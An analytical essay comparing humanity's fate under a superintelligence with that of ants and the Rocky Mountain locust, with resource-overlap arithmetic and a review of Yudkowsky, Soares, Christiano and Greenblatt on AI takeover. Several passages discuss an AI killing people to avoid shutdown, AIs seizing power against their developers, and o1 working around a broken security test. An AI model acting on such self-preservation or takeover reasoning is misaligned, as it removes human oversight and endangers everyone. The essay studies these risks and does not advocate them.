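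We resemble tramp ants in some ways, since we live almost everywhere and do well in places that people have disturbed. *Bugs scaring bugs* reports that the red imported fire ant reaches five to ten times its native density in the southern United States. *Discovering Native Ant Species* reports that it has spread to at least 620 counties or districts in mainland China since it was first reported there in 2004.

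But fire ants thrive because people keep making open, sunny ground for their own purposes, and that ground happens to suit the ants. We do well among farms and cities because we built them for ourselves, so our success there is little evidence of how we would manage in surroundings that a superintelligence built for its own purposes.

In another way, humanity resembles Fiji's ants, because it is endemic to one planet. Mauritius shows that living everywhere in a limited area can be little protection. Forest once covered the whole island, and people have logged most of it since they settled there about 400 years ago. *Invasions, DNA barcodes, and rapid biodiversity assessment using ants of Mauritius* reports that surveys have found the nine known endemic ant species only in upland forest on mountaintops. Many more may have lived in the lowlands. Living all over Mauritius kept an ant species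 safe in 1600, but only until people were able to clear the island.

Lockwood makes a similar point about the locust in High Country News. He writes that the locust was numerous, ate almost anything and could move when times got hard, the same traits he expects readers to cite as reasons humans are different. It ate at least 50 kinds of plant. He says people get most of their food from corn, wheat and rice, which all belong to one plant family, though the three crops supply closer to half of calories. He also calculates that a locust scaled up to human size could travel 36,000 miles, nearly one and a half times around the Earth.

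Lockwood compares the swarm of 1875, which he puts at 10 billion locusts, with the number of people alive. If the usual figure of 12.5 trillion is right, there were about 1,500 locusts for every person alive today, which makes his point stronger. The locust didn't have enough safe places in the bad years. Lockwood admits that humans don't seem to have a bottleneck of this kind, then asks, "Or do we?" He suggests that the havens where people seek solace, such as wilderness preserves and clear streams, might be one. But he doesn't explain how losing them would wipe us out, and people aren't confined to anything like a few river valleys in Montana.

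### If humanity is all ants

The record is most reassuring for the ant family as a whole, which people have come nowhere near wiping out. But much of its safety comes from having so many species. They nest in soil, twigs and treetops and eat different things, so a change that ruins one species may suit another. Humans are a single species, and although we live in many different ways, our biology varies so little that one disease could infect nearly all of us.

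Ants are a biological family, and humans belong to one too, the great apes. The equivalent of "ants are doing fine" for that family is "some great ape will survive", which would be true if all humans died but chimpanzees survived. The other great apes aren't a comforting precedent either, since the IUCN lists all seven species as endangered or critically endangered, although they are far more intelligent than ants.

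In the comments on Katja Grace's essay about trading with ants, one reader wrote that ants are "actually doing just fine" and that human civilisation has hardly threatened their existence. Another replied that nobody knows this, and pointed to declines in other insects. The reply relied partly on a claim that 40 percent of insect species may go extinct, which comes from the 2019 review that Simmons and colleagues criticised. But the reply was right that the worldwide trend for ants is unknown.

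The first commenter conceded that the data were poor but reported that ants in their Northern Virginia yard had stayed about as common for 30 years. The commenter also cited a chatbot's answer that most ant species were not threatened. The answer gave two examples of threatened ants, the "Lord Howe Island stick ant" and the "Christmas Island red crab ant", but neither exists. The real animals are a stick insect and a crab.

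The chatbot also gave an estimate of 500 to 5,000 extinctions a year, which the commenter compared with 10,000 to 20,000 new species. The second figure counts species that biologists have just discovered. Nearly all of them had existed for at least thousands of years, so they don't offset extinctions.

The second commenter objected to the reasoning rather than the numbers, and argued that even if new species did fill the gaps, this would not help a species that had died out. An AI civilisation might keep the total mass of living things about the same while replacing people with cockroaches, which would do people no good. That seems right, because the survival of a wider group matters to someone who cares about that group, but people who worry about human extinction care about humans.

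The first commenter also argued that some extinctions are less complete than they sound. Polar bears can breed with other bears, so some of their genes could survive the species, as Neanderthal genes survive in people. This is a fair point about polar bears, but human extinction would be more complete, because the Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago and we have no living relative that could carry on our genes.

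### Spread, recovery and the economy

The first commenter's better question was why humans in particular would die out, when we can live in many climates and change our surroundings to suit us. Vermeer makes this argument in more detail. His three-person team started from the hypothesis that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out, and then tried to disprove it.

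They found that firing every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors. A germ that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of germs could probably kill a larger share, but some communities would cut themselves off, and an AI would have to reach those too. These communities would matter for the same reason as the fire ant colonies that the bait never reached.

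Living all over the world doesn't protect humans from a danger in the air they all share. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of the most powerful greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic people make in a year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some catastrophes from the distant past might kill everyone if they happened today.

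Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control would not need to hurry. It could make some people kill others, or hunt down the survivors over centuries. This is a good reply to the argument about isolated communities if the AI wants everyone dead. But an AI that only wanted a particular area, like a builder clearing a site, would have no reason to hunt people living elsewhere.

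Humans are much worse than ants at recovering from losses. Suppose that 820,000 people survive and their number grows by 2 percent a year. Getting back to 8.2 billion, a 10,000-fold increase, would take

ln(10,000) / ln(1.02) ≈ 465 years.

If each fire ant colony founded ten new ones a year, the population could lose 90 percent of its colonies every year and still increase. A human population growing by 4 percent a year, close to the fastest that any country has grown through births alone, would shrink if something killed an extra 4 percent of it annually. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a slow-breeding relative of the dugong, within 27 years of its scientific discovery in 1741. Humans are also large mammals that breed slowly, so comparing us with insects is probably too optimistic.

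People also depend on one another over far greater distances than ants do. An ant colony gets what it needs from the ground around it and would be unaffected if every colony on another continent died. A large city would run short of food within weeks if fuel, power and shipping stopped. A breakdown in trade could therefore kill a great many people even if nobody attacked them. It would be much less likely to kill everyone, because some people grow their own food, and a few million people lived without global trade before farming began.

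For now, this dependence also gives people some protection. Power stations and chip factories need human workers, whereas dam builders have never needed ants to run the turbines. Vermeer's team thought an AI would need four things to wipe us out, including the ability to carry on without us. The protection would last only until machines could do the work themselves.

### Ants did not make us

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer also points out that humans and ants both evolved, whereas AI is "of our own creation". He thinks this difference doesn't matter for his purposes, because he is asking what it would look like if humans had somehow come to do what ants wanted, not how ants could have got control over us.

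His answers are imagined memoirs, and they are mostly discouraging. In one, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when the colonies start to die. In another, they understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may only do things that ants would recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use a fungicide. In a third, humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they farm the animals and release them beside colonies to spear them.

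It matters a good deal for the outcome claim that people make AI, whereas ants did not make people. Ants have never had any influence over what people want, but developers have at least some influence over what their AI wants. A participant in another online discussion imagined that ants had programmed our brains to find them as lovable as puppies, and suggested that we might still kill a few when we had to but would mostly leave them alone. Somebody replied that an AI would be so much more powerful than us that its origin would hardly matter. That reply confuses what an AI can do, which depends on its power, with what it wants. The real difficulty is whether developers can give an AI the aims they intend, and Conitzer's stories suggest that even well-meant aims could turn out badly.

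Having made the AI could also put us in more danger, because people who have built one superintelligence could build another that might rival the first. That would give the first a reason to get rid of us, and ants have never given us a reason like that. We can't tell from the insect record which effect would be larger, since no insect has ever made something more powerful than itself.

### Why the motive claim survives

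The claim about motive doesn't depend on whether humanity corresponds to a colony, a species or all ants. Builders destroy single nests without hating ants, and settlers probably destroyed a whole species of locust because they wanted land. Nobody has destroyed an entire family of insects this way, but builders would have the same reasons for flooding a million nests as for flooding one, and the number destroyed would depend on the size of the project.

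Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios "could happen by accident", and that the AI would have to make extinction its objective. It could do so without hating anyone, just as people can kill deliberately without ill will. An AI that killed everyone to stop them from switching it off would be acting on purpose and might feel nothing. If Vermeer is right, the dam is a poor example, because there the killing is a side effect. The kitchen exterminator, who needs the ants gone but needn't hate them, would be a better one.

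The locust is also a reason to doubt that extinction has to be deliberate. Vermeer's team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change, but not a stronger species gradually taking over the places a weaker one needs, which is probably what killed the locust. Unlike locusts, people would notice this and try to stop it, so they would die out only if they noticed too late or were already too weak to resist.

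## Resource overlap and scale of use

The Rocky Mountain locust probably died out because farmers wanted the few valleys it depended on. Most ants have survived because people don't want, or haven't yet taken, most of the places where ants can live. A weaker party can survive a stronger one's indifference if it still has enough to live on. That depends on whether both need the same things and how much the stronger one takes.

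### What the weaker party keeps

Let *o* be the resource overlap, the share of what the weaker party needs that the stronger party also wants. Let *s* be the scale of use, the fraction of that shared part that the stronger party takes. The weaker party keeps

1 − *os*

of what it needs, and it survives only if this is more than some minimum, *m*.

Suppose half of an ant species' habitat is woods and half is meadows, and people want only the meadows. The overlap is then 0.5. If people build on 40 percent of the meadows, the ants keep 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80 percent of their habitat. Even if people build on every meadow, the ants keep the woods. If people wanted the woods too, the overlap would be 1, and the ants would keep some habitat only as long as people chose not to take all of it or were unable to.

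We have to apply the model to each need separately, because having plenty of one resource doesn't make up for lacking another. Between outbreaks, the locust lived only in its refuge valleys, so *o* and *s* were both close to 1 for that habitat. Yet settlers could have ploughed every valley and still left the locust at least 99.85 percent of the area it damaged in 1874.

The minimum, *m*, can also be well above zero. In the metapopulation model of the locust, *m* is the local extinction rate divided by the colonisation rate. With the invented figures, *m* came to 0.5.

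For humans, *m* varies widely between needs. If 5,000 survivors could revive the species, they would need about 30 square kilometres of farmland at today's average of 0.6 hectares per person. But everyone needs breathable air and a tolerable temperature, and a fairly small change in either could kill most people.

A stronger party can also spoil things it doesn't want. Councils have no use for the leaves in a hedge, but their street lamps still make it a worse place for caterpillars. If by-products ruin a share *p* of whatever the stronger party leaves, the weaker one keeps only

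(1 − *os*)(1 − *p*).

### How much people take from ants

People have built on very little of the Earth. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports 63 square metres of built-up land per person in *World’s constructed areas expanding twice as fast as the population since 1975* (2025). That is about 517,000 square kilometres for 8.2 billion people. Farms cover nearly a hundred times as much, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025).

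| Land in 2023 | Billion hectares | Share of all land |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crops | 1.6 | 12% |
| Permanent meadow and pasture | 3.2 | 25% |
| Forest | 4.05 | 31% |
| Desert, ice, built-up and other land | 4.15 | 32% |
| Built-up land alone | 0.05 | 0.4% |

Ants as a whole would keep about 87 percent of the land if none could live among crops or buildings, and 63 percent if none could live on pasture either. Both figures understate the land ants can use, since many nest in fields, pastures and towns. They are also based on area alone, although a hectare of tropical forest holds far more ants than a hectare of desert. For an ant that lived only in the lowland forest of Mauritius, *os* was close to 1.

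Researchers also measure what people take by plant growth, which ultimately feeds nearly all ants. They add the plants that people harvest or burn to the growth lost because fields and towns produce less than the natural vegetation would, then divide the total by what that vegetation would produce in a year. By this measure, people took 13 percent of the land's potential plant growth in 1910 and 25 percent in 2005. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to map how intensively people use land, in squares less than a kilometre across.

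Between 1910 and 2005, the human population grew fourfold and economic output 17-fold, but the amount of plant growth people took only doubled. A much more powerful economy therefore doesn't have to take proportionally more of what other species need. Part of the reason is that people relied less on burning wood and other plants and more on coal, oil and gas, which warmed the climate. That shift slowed the rise in *s* but raised *p*.

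### Whether a superintelligence would want the same things

Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. In 2025, readers of the book argued on an internet forum about whether humans would fare worse alongside a superintelligence than ants have alongside humans.

One reader thought the book showed only that a superintelligence would push us aside. This reader argued that people sometimes step on an anthill, but ants as a whole survive because people and ants want such different things. The reader also thought that a machine far more intelligent than us might use energy sources we don't know about, and would usually find it easier to leave things as they were than to take them apart.

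A second participant asked what these other resources could be. A machine might tap the heat inside the Earth or surround the Sun with solar collectors, but beyond that it would need new physics. The first reader admitted that an early superintelligence would probably want electricity from existing power stations. This matters because people depend on those power stations too, and it might have to compete for them before it could build alternatives.

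Resource overlap can also grow with the scale of use. A few solar panels in a desert hardly affect ants, but panels over most of the world's meadows would block the light needed by the plants that feed the ants there.

The second participant also pointed out that ants gain from sharing some needs with people, who preserve forests and clean air partly for their own benefit. A machine that didn't breathe could let the oxygen run down or the rain turn toxic without harming itself. Different needs would reduce *o*, but they would also give the machine one less reason to keep *p* low.

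The same participant argued that people are easier to ruin than ants. If machines took the oil fields and left us the firewood, they said, science and long-distance food transport would collapse and 90 percent of people would starve. The 90 percent is a guess, but synthetic fertiliser, made mostly from natural gas and coal, helps feed roughly half the world. The participant also guessed that there might be twice as many ants without humans, which is probably too high. Even if farmland now had no ants and would otherwise have an average number, removing farms would raise the total to only about 1.6 times what it is now.

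A third participant thought that people spare anthills only because they can't yet use them profitably. An anthill contains carbon and silicon, which are useful for making computers, but nobody can extract them cheaply enough. People could cover anthills with solar panels, but they have cheaper places to put them. Better technology would make more things worth taking apart. The first reader replied that better technology could also make a powerful being more precise, so that it disturbed less.

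Some evidence supports the reply. According to FAO, the world's farmland shrank by about 2 percent between 2001 and 2023, while the value of what a hectare produced rose by more than 60 percent. But the history of milkweed, the monarch butterfly's food plant, supports the third participant. Once American farmers had crops that tolerated glyphosate, they could kill the milkweed in their fields without taking any new land. Using land more precisely can also remove the last resource that another species was getting from it.

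### From 20 terawatts to 100,000

The third participant assumed that a superintelligent economy would grow by at least 33 percent a year and concluded that it would be worth a dollar for every atom in the solar system in under 300 years. At 33 percent growth, today's world economy of about $110 trillion would take closer to 350 years to reach that value. The comparison is also of little use for estimating physical demand, because an economy can grow in value without using more atoms.

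Energy is easier to compare with what living things need. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) from all sources, and about 100,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the ground and sea. If energy use grows by a fraction *g* a year, it reaches that level after

ln(100,000 / 20) / ln(1 + *g*) years.

That is about 290 years at 3 percent and 30 years at 33 percent. The table adds three other levels.

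| Energy use | Terawatts | Years at 3% | Years at 33% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 1,200 | 140 | 14 |
| Enough waste heat to warm the Earth by 10°C | 18,000 | 230 | 24 |
| All the sunlight reaching the ground and sea | 100,000 | 290 | 30 |
| The Sun's entire output | 380 trillion | 1,030 | 107 |

Both growth rates are assumptions. Three percent is close to the recent growth of the world economy, though energy use has grown more slowly. Growth of 33 percent would double energy use about every two and a half years, and the forum participant did not explain how they arrived at that figure. Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, an average of roughly 0.05 terawatts, and much of that was for ordinary computing rather than AI. Today's AI therefore takes very little of what people need, so the argument depends on future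 growth.

Waste heat could become a problem before the machines ran short of sunlight. Nearly all the energy anyone uses ends up as heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but nuclear power, or power beamed down from space, adds heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. Because a hotter Earth radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, an extra *P* terawatts would raise the average surface temperature from 288 kelvin (15°C) to roughly

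288 × (1 + *P* / 122,000)^(1/4).

Releasing an extra 100,000 terawatts of heat would raise Earth's average surface temperature to about 61°C. This estimate leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would trap more heat, and any attempt to reflect sunlight away. An AI powered by nuclear fusion could therefore kill people with its waste heat without using any of their land or sunlight.

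Heat also gives machines a reason to stop growing on Earth, since computers need cooling, though they could put most of their industry in space. Shortages of materials or the time it takes to build factories might slow growth much sooner. Any steady growth rate also gives absurd results if extended far enough. The Joint Research Centre's figures imply that built-up land has almost tripled since 1975, and at that rate buildings would cover all land in about 260 years.

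A superintelligence might also not want so much energy. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a range of machines that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat adjusts the heating. At the other extreme, a machine that did everything possible to control the temperature might upgrade the house, buy research and eventually build "a vast mining empire". Only this second machine has a use for nearly unlimited resources. Grace thinks customers would often prefer something nearer the thermostat, because a machine that pursues a slightly wrong goal without limit is dangerous to its owner.

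In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (MIRI, 2024), Yudkowsky argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another. Companies make more money from AI that keeps trying when a task is hard. He gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that found a way around a broken security test instead of giving up. This is good evidence that training can make a model persistent, but weaker evidence that the model would seek more energy after finishing its task. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require every superintelligence to be ambitious, though. Even if most used few resources, one that sought more could take the rest unless the others stopped it.

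### What it would cost to spare us

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans would use the biosphere as fuel. He recalls, without having checked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. The AI could also take the Sun's energy, he argues, and even if it left living things alone, they would freeze once it enclosed the Sun.

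Plants on land contain roughly 450 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning them would release about 125 megajoules per square metre of land, the energy of about eight days of average sunlight. An AI could do this only once, and if it already used all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface, it would gain less than two extra days of energy.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that sparing people would take almost none of a superintelligence's resources. He guessed that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion into space by about a month.

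A month's delay costs so little because the universe is so big. As space expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. The farthest that a spacecraft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could ever get to is about 16.5 billion light years away, by today's distances. That limit shrinks by about one light year a year. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so each year it shrinks by about

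3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 5.5 billion. A month's delay would lose about 15 parts in a trillion, which is within Christiano's range.

Christiano argued that if keeping humans alive took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a slight wish to do so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment and on worshipping gods that most other people don't believe in. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy, like ours, so it was unreasonable to be confident that none of them would favour us. But he recognised that a slight wish to harm us could matter just as much.

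In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would give up very little by sparing us, but he doesn't think this would save us. The Earth intercepts only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so an AI that built a shell of solar collectors would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he won't give you that unless he has a reason to. Yudkowsky also doesn't think that a large solar system makes us safer. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 billion watts would keep everyone going, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. An AI with only one planet could therefore spare us, but even an AI with the whole solar system would have no reason to leave the gap unless it cared about us.

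He also rejects the hope that we could trade for the sunlight we need. Under the theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make its own hot dogs and buns, and 25 if it trades with a less productive neighbour. But if seizing the neighbour's land would save it two hours, it would gain more by doing that than by trading. People have protected honeybees because they are useful, but only while the bees bring in more money than they cost to keep.

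Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore agree that sparing humans would take very little of an AI's resources, but disagree about whether an AI would care enough to do it. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as giving it the values we want. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky add that it would have to care in the right way. People who love nature might still want to get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that cared about us might likewise want to alter us. Or it might care about all animals about equally and build a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.

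People's treatment of ants supports both sides. Germans who move wood ant mounds out of the way of building projects surely spend more than a trillionth of humanity's income on it, so people care about ants more than Christiano's argument requires. But German law gives most ant species no special protection. Sparing all ants would also require us to give up farmland, a far larger share of our resources than an AI that could use whole galaxies would give up to spare humans.

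Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to put numbers on the disagreement in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He assumed that AIs working against their developers' intentions had already taken power. He thought it about 85 percent likely that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because someone else, such as aliens, would reward them for it. He gave a 20 percent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves

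0.85 × 0.8 = 68 percent

for a motive that exists and is enough. After allowing for other dangers, including killing during the takeover itself, he estimated that about half of all people would die and that the chance of human extinction was about 25 percent. A commenter put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would reduce the 68 percent to 12 at most. Neither had data to base a figure on.

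Greenblatt described several cases in which slight care for people would not be enough to save them. An impatient AI might object strongly to a month's delay. Several AIs racing one another might each fear losing if they spared people. Christiano thought that conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because a few days' lead could give one AI a much larger share of everything. An AI might also want the Earth in particular, for example as a giant data centre. Sparing the land we live on could then mean giving up a large part of what it wanted, however big the universe is.

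An AI that cared slightly about people might also preserve very little else. Greenblatt pointed out that it could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people alive in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.
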